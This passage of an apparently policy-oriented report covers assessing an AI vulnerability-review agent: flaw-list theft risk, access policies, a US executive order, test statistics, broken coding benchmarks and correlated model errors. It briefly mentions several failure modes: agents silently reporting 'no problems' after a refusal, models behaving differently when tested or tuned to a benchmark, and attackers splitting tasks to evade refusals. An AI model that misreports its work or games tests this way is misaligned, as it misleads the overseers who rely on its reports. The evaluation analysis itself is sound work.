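If 90 flaws are found a year and each takes 20 days to repair, an average of about five known, unfixed flaws are on file at any time. If repairs take five days, that average falls to about 1.2.

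| Time from alarm to repair | Average number on file | Chance that the list is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 4.9 | Under 1% |
| 5 days | 1.2 | 29% |
| 12 hours | 0.12 | 88% |

The last column assumes that the tool finds vulnerabilities at random times through the year. An intruder who copied the list on a random day would almost always get at least one unrepaired vulnerability under the slowest repair schedule and usually none under the fastest. The NCSC now advises organizations to repair vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. That may be unrealistic on an isolated network, where staff have to carry each repair in and test it before installing it.

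Time should be counted from when the agent flags a possible flaw, because even unchecked alerts are useful to a thief, who would need to examine only five or six of them to find a real flaw.

The number of unrepaired flaws on the list also depends on when the reviews happen. If the agent reviewed all 20,000 components in one 30-day campaign, it would find three flaws a day, and with 20-day repairs the list would reach 60. The average over the year would still be about five, but a theft of the list during that month would be far more damaging. Spreading the reviews over the year keeps the list short but leaves some flaws undiscovered for longer. The owner could also review components in batches small enough for the repair team to keep up.

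A finding can remain sensitive after the flaw is fixed, because another organization may run the same component without the fix. Sharing the finding lets that organization protect itself, but each new recipient is another place someone could steal it from.

The review agent can still be worth using despite these risks. Without it, the 90 flaws would still be on the network, and an intruder with a good tool could find them. The list adds danger because an intruder who steals it doesn't have to search for the flaws. Whether the repairs outweigh that danger depends on how likely a theft is, and before signing, the official has to decide how much risk of theft is acceptable for the mission.

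### Who may use the tool, and for what

Providers can limit misuse by controlling who uses a model and what it will do for them. Irregular describes a range of responses to a risky request: allow it, allow it and monitor the user, allow it after checking the user's identity, refuse it and monitor the user, or simply refuse it. A provider has to choose among the policies below or combine them.

| Policy | What it does about attackers | What it costs defenders |
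|---|---|---|
| Open use | Little, unless the provider monitors use and acts on what it sees | No lost help, but attackers get the same tool |
| Refusal by type of request | Blocks plainly harmful requests | Lost help with legitimate testing and research |
| Vetted users | Keeps unknown users away from advanced functions | Delay and paperwork, and no access for those outside the list |
| Separate versions | Keeps the less restricted version in fewer hands | Extra testing, since results from one version may not hold for another |

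The same type of request may serve attack or defence, so refusing by type, though it seems the simplest policy, can't reliably separate the two. An attacker can also claim to be testing their own system or break a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Attackers used both methods in Anthropic's 2025 case. Irregular accepts that every such policy will refuse some honest users and help some dishonest ones. It suggests weighing how harmful the request looks, how much expertise it involves, the user's history and the timing.

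Timing is the most awkward of these. Irregular suggests that a provider might refuse to write attacks for newly published flaws but allow them for older ones that most organizations should have fixed. This denies help to attackers during the most dangerous days, but also to defenders who want to check their own systems immediately, just when the NCSC wants them to act within hours.

A refusal can also cause a silent error. If the model behind the review agent refuses to work out how an attacker could exploit a component, the agent might still report that it found no problems. Testers should check that the agent returns "not reviewed" for that component instead.

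Vetting users avoids much of this. A provider that knows a customer is a security team can allow requests it would refuse from a stranger. This disadvantages organizations that haven't been vetted, which are often small and have few security staff. Anthropic widened access to Mythos from roughly 50 organizations to 200 on 2 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. That still left out nearly every hospital, bank and local utility. Vetting also doesn't protect against a trusted employee who turns hostile.

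Separate versions let a provider keep strict safeguards for the public and relax them for approved defenders, but an assessor can then rely on test results from the wrong version. AISI's Zero Energy results come from models with their safeguards switched off, so they show what a thief or an approved user might get rather than what the public can do. Tests of a public version can also mislead an assessor about a less restricted one. The evidence in the package has to come from the version that will run on the network, with the same safeguards.

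Providers usually watch for misuse on their own servers, but they can't do so when the model runs on a network with no outside connection. The agency that runs the review agent then has to watch for misuse itself, including misuse by its own analysts.

All of these controls weaken as similar models become freely available. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run, perform on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

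Defenders can still use the lead if they move quickly. An agent that takes a year to review 20,000 components would cover only a third to three-fifths of them in four to seven months, even if it started on the day of the model's release. The owner should therefore have it review the most exposed components first.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government has tried to secure some of this lead for defenders. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies build a classified benchmarking process to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model crosses that threshold after consulting other officials.

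The rest depends on the developer's consent. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It also works with the government to choose those partners, which would use the early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. Nothing in the order may be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

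The order also creates a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and willing companies coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. This could spare defenders a lot of duplicated work, but it could also gather unfixed flaws from many organizations in one place. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that model details and threat data concentrated in federal systems may become a target. If 50 offices like the review agent's each contributed an average of five open findings, the clearinghouse would hold about 250.

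The framework remains hard to judge. It met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), and it was still unpublished when Conner wrote on 13 October. The NSA's deputy director also declined to say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

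Mingyan Liu objects, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the agency is responsible for catching its mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while cleared government agencies keep the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order gives none. Without criteria, officials could show favouritism, and a Cato Institute analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware fears that they could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration.

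There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that publication could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A developer that knew the test could also train a model to do well or badly on it. Congress could still receive an unclassified summary that leaves out the test questions, but Hickok points out that the order doesn't require one and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

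The case for speed is that the lead is short. If open-weight developers keep to their own schedules, a 30-day review uses up between a seventh and a quarter of a four-to-seven-month lead. The 90 days in an earlier draft would have used between three-sevenths and three-quarters. During the review, the government can strengthen its own systems, but hospitals and power companies have to wait. An outside assessor would add to the delay unless it worked alongside the NSA. Liu accepts that outside assessment takes time and money, but considers both manageable because the research centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

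Secrecy is a better reason for not publishing the benchmark than for refusing the independent check Liu demands, because cleared assessors can examine a secret test. The Risk Management Framework already separates the assessor from the authorizing official, and classified systems go through that process. The NSA could accept a similar separation without revealing anything to adversaries.

The Congressional Research Service notes that important models may escape the voluntary review if developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. An official therefore can't treat the lack of a "covered" label as evidence that a model is harmless. A "covered" label does support stricter limits on copying the model and on who may use it. The review agent's owner still has to measure the agent's misses and false alarms on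 the network's own software, because the benchmark measures a different ability.

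## How much a test can prove

Suppose the owner of the hypothetical review agent runs it on some flawed components and it catches every one. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero, because an agent that misses one flaw in fifty will often pass a short test without a miss. The size of the test determines how high the true rate could plausibly be.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

If a system fails on a proportion p of its inputs, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

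(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials the limit is about 1%, and getting it below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. It means that a system at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. A system that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how many of the systems tested are bad.

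For the review agent's miss rate, only flawed components count as trials. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 of them, all caught. The network has about 100 flawed components a year, so collecting 299 would take three years even if somebody knew about every flaw. A test that allows some misses needs more:

| Misses in the test | Flawed components needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Years to collect them |
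|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 473 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 628 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 773 | 7.7 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they keep adding components until the agent passes, a bad agent's chance of passing rises above 5%.

The shortest test also rejects many good agents. An agent that misses 0.5% of flaws, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. Even one that misses 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. The review agent misses 10% and would almost never pass. If it missed ten of 100 flaws in a year's test, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 16%, and the authorizing official should see that figure as well as the 10%.

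A 1% miss rate may also be less reassuring than it sounds. With 100 flawed components a year, the agent would have a 63% chance of missing at least one that year. To show that this chance is no more than 5%, testers would need to see the agent catch 5,841 flawed components without a miss, and that is more than 58 years' supply.

### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take for software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or about one in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy of a system that just met this requirement would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114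 years.

Extrapolating from the faults that testers find and repair can still require impractically long testing, though some engineers hoped it would save time. Butler and Finelli tried it on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

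Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail together. But testers can't confirm independence without observing joint failures, which are even rarer than single-version failures. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, joint failures would occur about once in ten billion hours. If they were actually a thousand times as common, testers would probably still see none in 100 years. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent versions would have.

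This argument also applies to adding a second review agent, which may have the same blind spots as the first. To show directly that the pair misses less than 1% of flawed components, the owner needs to test it on 299 of them, as many as for one agent.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. They concluded that someone with no prior opinion of the program should put the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing at t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000.

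Repairs give diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and helps less. In the records of one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

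Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on extreme reliability. UK nuclear guidance already took this approach. Assessors were never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to add separate safety mechanisms. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

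The review agent doesn't need to be nearly this reliable, and it could probably review 299 components quickly, but there are too few components whose flaws somebody has already confirmed. As Butler and Finelli point out, testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the program. Testers can plant known faults to get more cases, but then they have to show that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones.

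### Counting evidence from before the test

Bayesian statistics can use evidence gathered before the test. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then revises these probabilities using the test results. The initial probabilities are called a prior, and few assessors have enough evidence to justify a complete one. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the parts they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those parts.

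Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, set out the basic case. The assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. The mission needs only a looser bound, b. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly ε if the developers met their goal and just above b if they didn't, because a system barely over the limit is the hardest bad system to expose. After n clean trials, the assessor can claim this much confidence that the system is within the bound:

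confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For a review agent, the goal might be one miss in 1,000 flaws and the bound one in 100. The formula then gives the following numbers of trials:

| Confidence before the test that the agent meets the goal | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the bound |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 75% confidence needs about a third fewer trials than the 299 that the ordinary method requires. One who starts with 95% confidence needs no test, so the starting figure matters a great deal. Another agency's documented results with the same frozen model on similar software would be a reasonable basis for that figure, but a vendor's assurances would not.

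Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify much confidence, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A good record of past projects also proves less than it seems to. If a development method has succeeded five times out of five, someone with no prior opinion should put the chance of a sixth success at 6 in 7. The conservative method requires the assessor to state the starting confidence as a number that others can challenge, though these doubts remain.

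In a less cautious calculation, it can be hard to see how much the result depends on the prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start with a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely. On that prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. When they keep only three coarse statements from the same prior and assume the worst about the rest, the requirement rises to 46,861. The first figure is lower mostly because of details of the prior that an assessor might have no evidence for.

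One failure raises the requirement to 9,229 demands with the full prior and 52,320 with the conservative one. If the assessor has made only one statement like those in the table above, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, no matter how many other demands succeed. Salako and Muhammad say that to avoid this, the assessor needs strong evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

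### Where the trials come from

The calculations so far assume that testers draw the trials at random from the operational profile, the mix and frequency of inputs that the system will meet in service. Suppose 80 of the network's 100 flaws are coding errors, of which the agent catches 78, and 20 are unsafe settings, of which it catches 12. A test collection built from public reports might contain 95 coding errors for every 5 unsafe settings. The agent would miss about 4.4% of that collection but 10% of the flaws on the network. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Some models also recognize tests and may behave differently in them, so even a perfectly representative mix might not be enough.

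An attacker who knows about the agent's weakness wouldn't choose inputs at random but would plant only unsafe settings, and the agent would miss 40% of them. An attacker with a stolen copy of the agent could rewrite a component until the copy passed it, and the agent on the network would then probably pass it too. Running more random trials doesn't address either threat, because it only measures the average miss rate more precisely. The owner should report a separate miss rate for each kind of flaw and have skilled testers search for components that fool the agent. Finding none would be some reassurance, but a more determined attacker may still succeed.

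The 3/n rule also requires independent trials, meaning that one trial's result does not make the same result more likely in another. Suppose the 299 flawed components contain copies of only 30 faulty libraries. An agent that recognizes the flaw in one copy will probably recognize it in the others, so the test provides little more information than 30 trials would. Thirty clean trials give an upper bound of nearly 10%, compared with 1% for 299 independent ones.

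Salako and Zhao show that when an assessor doubts that test results are independent, more clean tests can lower confidence in a system. In their example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that the system meets its goal but suspects that the results may be linked. A run of clean tests first raises confidence in the required bound, then lowers it if the run goes on long enough, because the test cases may have been too easy or the scoring may have overlooked failures. Software simple enough to be perfect, such as some reactor protection systems, can avoid this decline, but Salako and Zhao don't expect perfection from machine learning.

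The system must also stay the same during the test. A vendor could easily replace the model behind the review agent several times in the three years it takes to collect 299 flaws, and results from the old version would not establish the new one's miss rate. Repairs raise a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that only a long period without failures afterwards can show that a repair did no harm.

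Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after a fault is repaired, it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to discard the earlier results and start counting again. If a system fails on its tenth trial, starting again adds only ten trials to the 4,602 needed with the full prior, while keeping the failure on the record doubles the total.

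### When the answer key is wrong

Testers score outputs against a reference standard, which they treat as correct but which may contain errors. The review agent's office could easily end up with a bad one. If nobody re-examines the components that the agent passes, almost every flaw the office knows about will be one that the agent caught. After three years the office would have a list of 270 confirmed flaws, all caught by the agent, and would not know about the 30 it missed. Applying the 3/n rule to that list would put the miss rate below about 1.1%, although the true rate is 10%.

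Random mistakes in the labels do a different kind of damage. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong 1% of the time, while the labels are wrong 2% of the time, independently of the system. Out of 10,000 outputs, testers would see:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 9,702 score as right | 198 score as wrong |
| System wrong | 98 score as wrong | 2 score as right |

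The system appears wrong 296 times, or about 3% of the time, but two thirds of those cases are label errors. A perfect system would appear wrong 2% of the time. Officials could not sensibly require a measured error rate of 1% on this test, because a system could meet it only by matching some of the incorrect labels.

The effect is much worse when flaws are rare. If somebody labelled all 20,000 components and got 2% of them wrong at random, the "flawed" label would cover 398 sound components and only 98 flawed ones. The review agent would rightly pass nearly all of the 398, and each one it passed would count as a miss. Its measured miss rate would be about 81% instead of 10%. Testers can avoid this by requiring a working attack before they label a component flawed.

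Experts can recheck the 296 disagreements in the table and remove the label errors they find. They would still miss the two cases in which the system and the label are both wrong. Two cases hardly matter, but there would be more if the system and the labels tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if a similar model helped write the labels. If half of the system's 100 errors were in cases with wrong labels, rechecking the disagreements would find only the other 50, and testers would report an error rate of 0.5%, half the true rate.

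### Faulty scoring in two coding benchmarks

Two widely used tests of programming skill show how hard it is to get the reference standard right. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In each task, a model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faulty tasks had passed this expert review.

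OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task's tests failed any program that lacked a function called "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

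The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a perfect model would score about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In at least one case, its reasoning contained details from the project's later release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original descriptions or fixes, so they had evidently seen them in training. The benchmark therefore marked some correct work as wrong and gave models credit for remembering answers.

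OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

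*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole benchmark posted on the forum LessWrong, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate was higher, but it also included tasks whose tests let incomplete work pass. OpenAI's engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' own histories.

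The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn a model only 70%, so at least ten points of the top score must come from broken tasks.

When scoring a tool that looks for flaws, accepting wrong work is more dangerous than rejecting correct work, and an audit can easily miss it. The audit of SWE-bench Verified began with tasks that a model often failed, so it was suited to finding correct work that had been rejected, but not to finding false passes. An auditor can look for false passes by rechecking a random sample of passes. If all 299 passes in a sample are genuine, the 3/n rule puts the share of false passes below about 1%.

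The same check would be much less useful on the components the review agent passes in service. Only 10 of those 19,512 components are flawed, so a random sample of 299 has an 86% chance of missing all 10.

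## Finding errors that give no sign

The obvious way to look for the invented review agent's ten misses is to have analysts recheck some of the 19,512 components it passed. But a random audit of 300 would probably find none of them:

chance of finding none ≈ (1 − 300 ÷ 19,512)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

A clean audit would also prove very little. Under the 3/n rule, it would show only that fewer than about 1% of the components are flawed, which could still be about 190 of the 19,512. An agent that caught 90 flaws and missed 190 would have missed two thirds of them, yet it would have about a 5% chance of passing the audit.

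Analysts would have to recheck about 5,050 components to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten misses. At half a day each, that is roughly ten times the work of checking a year's alarms. This figure holds only if analysts recognize every flaw they look at. If they recognized only half, they would find nothing in 93% of audits of 300 components.

The office can improve its chances of finding a miss by auditing the components that look most suspicious. Suppose the agent also ranks the components by how suspicious they look, and six of its ten misses are among the 1,000 highest-ranked components that it passed. A random audit of 300 of those 1,000 has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the six. The audit can't find the other four, which rank lower because the agent found nothing odd about them.

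Testers can learn more by planting flaws, comparing two reviewers, requiring outputs that someone can check, or following up on flaws discovered later.

### Planting known flaws

A seeded error is a known fault that testers plant to measure how often a reviewer finds it. Airports have long used this method to test screeners, the officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage. Real bombs almost never appear in the images, and people tend to miss rare targets. Threat image projection (TIP) software therefore inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray images of some real passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them.

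A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it inserted the item. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted image. If it didn't, staff examine the bag itself. The software records each hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these records from a European airport, covering 1,199,838 inserted images and 728 screeners. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had about one and a half times the odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

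Screeners' scores on inserted images still overstated how well they detected threats. In the covert tests, they found 79% of the items, a lower rate than on the inserted images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% to find 90% of actual threats. Even the 79% may not apply to a real attack, because the airport's quality control team set the rules for choosing and placing the items.

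Some inserted images are easy to spot because they look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the inserted images unrealistic. Screeners may also recognize images they have seen before. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. The average hit rate rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognize the images.

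The rise also made it harder to tell good screeners from weak ones. Reaching a common minimum standard of consistency took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the eighth. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate nears 90%. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended a large image library that represents the items screeners are supposed to find.

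The review agent's owner can use the same procedure. A separate team takes copies of 200 components, plants one flaw in each and confirms that an attack on it works. The team then adds the copies to the ordinary review queue but never puts them into service, and keeps a list so that nobody tries to repair them. If the agent catches 180 of the flaws, its estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%.

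This rate also gives an estimate of how many real flaws the agent missed:

estimated real flaws = real flaws caught ÷ catch rate on planted flaws = 90 ÷ 0.90 = 100

The agent caught 90, so it missed about ten. The interval would put the misses between about 7 and 16, which is far more useful than a clean audit that allows for as many as 190.

This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose the agent, like the screeners, found 79% of the real flaws but 90% of the planted ones. The 90 real flaws it caught would then be 79% of about 114, and it would have missed 24. The planted flaws also need to match the mix of real ones. In the earlier example, the agent caught 78 out of 80 coding errors, so testers who planted only coding errors would measure a catch rate of 97.5%.

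Real flaws from past software are probably the best models for planted ones. Many benchmarks create a test case by undoing a repair, which centres the change on the code that the repair touched. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead traced each flaw to the change that introduced it. They collected 265 cases from nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, and asked eight AI models to review the changes. The models caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws.

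In 68% of the misses, the agent flagged a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. If that share held for the best model, giving credit for naming the right file would raise its score from 78% to about 93%. Testers who plant flaws should therefore check the agent's explanation as well as the location.

Accreditors should also test the complete system. Yang and colleagues tested two security-focused programs that direct a model's work. OpenAI's program lowered the catch rate by 8.3 points, mostly because the agent reported nothing. Anthropic's program raised it by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at a higher cost.

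A model may have seen historical flaws in training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Testers can invent new flaws, but those may look artificial. They could plant both kinds and report the results separately, since a large gap would suggest that one set is misleading. Neither set can measure how the agent performs on kinds of flaws that nobody thought to plant.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who review the same components separately can estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose the first finds 60 flaws, the second finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 40 of the first reviewer's 60, or two thirds. If the second reviewer found two thirds of all the flaws, there must be 75:

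estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

Between them, the reviewers found 70 different flaws (60 + 50 − 40), so about five remain unseen.

This method is called capture-recapture because biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Software engineers adapted it by treating each inspector as a separate catch (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*).

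A small change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If the two lists shared 35 flaws instead of 40, the estimated total would be 86 and the number unseen about 11. The reviewers also have to confirm their findings before calculating the estimate, because false alarms that appear on only one list would push it up.

The bigger problem is that the simple formula assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the network had another 25 flaws of a kind that neither reviewer could recognize. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 75, but 30 flaws would remain unseen instead of five.

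Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that contained between 15 and 29 known defects. They formed teams of two to six inspectors from real inspection records and compared each estimate with the true number. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the versions was accurate enough to be useful, and some occasionally gave estimates that were far too high. Their preferred version accounts for some defects being harder to find than others, but with three inspectors its typical estimate was still 27% too low.

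Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues report in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most studies that evaluated capture-recapture during its first ten years in software inspection recommended the same version of the method. They also concluded that the field needed more practical experience with it.

For the review agent, the cost of human reviewers is a serious obstacle. Only one component in 200 is flawed, so analysts would have to examine about 12,000 components to find 60 flaws, even if they missed none. They could review only the few hundred most exposed components, but the estimate would then apply only to those. A second AI agent could review the whole network much more cheaply, but it may miss the same flaws as the first.

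Suppose the second agent also catches 90 of the 100 flaws and shares eight of the first agent's ten misses. Each agent finds two flaws that the other misses, and 88 flaws appear on both lists. The formula gives 90 × 90 ÷ 88, or about 92. The agents have already found 92 different flaws, so the office would conclude that none remain, although eight do.

### How often separate programs and models fail together

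*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

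Each program was very good on its own, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the programs' measured rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, one task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. The angle can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

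Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and the programs they tested were short. Supporters of the multi-version method also criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment does at least show that programmers working separately can produce closely related failures. Two earlier experiments could not have shown this, because the researchers who ran them assumed that an answer was correct whenever two programs agreed on it.

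In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the test with AI coding agents in place of students. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry test. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

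Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of this gain probably came from outvoting one program that caused more than half of all the individual failures. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, apparently because two members with the same fault outvoted the third.

Language models make similar mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different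 companies.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If two models both answer correctly but the key is wrong, they count as making the same error. That would affect accurate models most, so the true link between accuracy and shared errors may be weaker than it looks.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) avoids wrong answer keys of this kind by comparing forecasts with what later happened. On 568 questions, the errors of three model families had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old.

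Shared errors also make a model less reliable as a judge of another model. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The study by Yang and colleagues relies on a model as judge, Claude Opus 5.5, but this judge could compare each report with a description of the real flaw. Its verdicts matched those of a second judge 96.9% of the time, though both judges were Anthropic models. A small manual check provides better evidence. The researchers agreed with both judges on all 25 cases sampled from those where the judges agreed.

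Taking the majority answer from many models can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, including many that the vote got wrong.

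The office can avoid this loss when it searches for flaws, because an analyst can test any flaw that even one agent reports. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the best model missed 58 of the 265 flaws, while the eight models combined missed 23. Checking every model's alarms would therefore have found 35 more flaws than checking only the best model's. With two agents like the review agent, however, the office might have to check up to 796 false alarms instead of 398.

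The four best models each found about three quarters of the 265 flaws. If they had failed independently, those four alone would have left only about one flaw undetected (265 × 0.25⁴), far fewer than the 23 that remained.

An owner who wants to add a second agent can plant flaws and count how many both agents miss. If each agent misses 20 of 200 and their misses are independent, about two flaws should get past both (200 × 0.1 × 0.1). If 16 get past both, the second agent adds little protection, and the owner should look for a different kind of reviewer, such as a conventional analysis program or a person.

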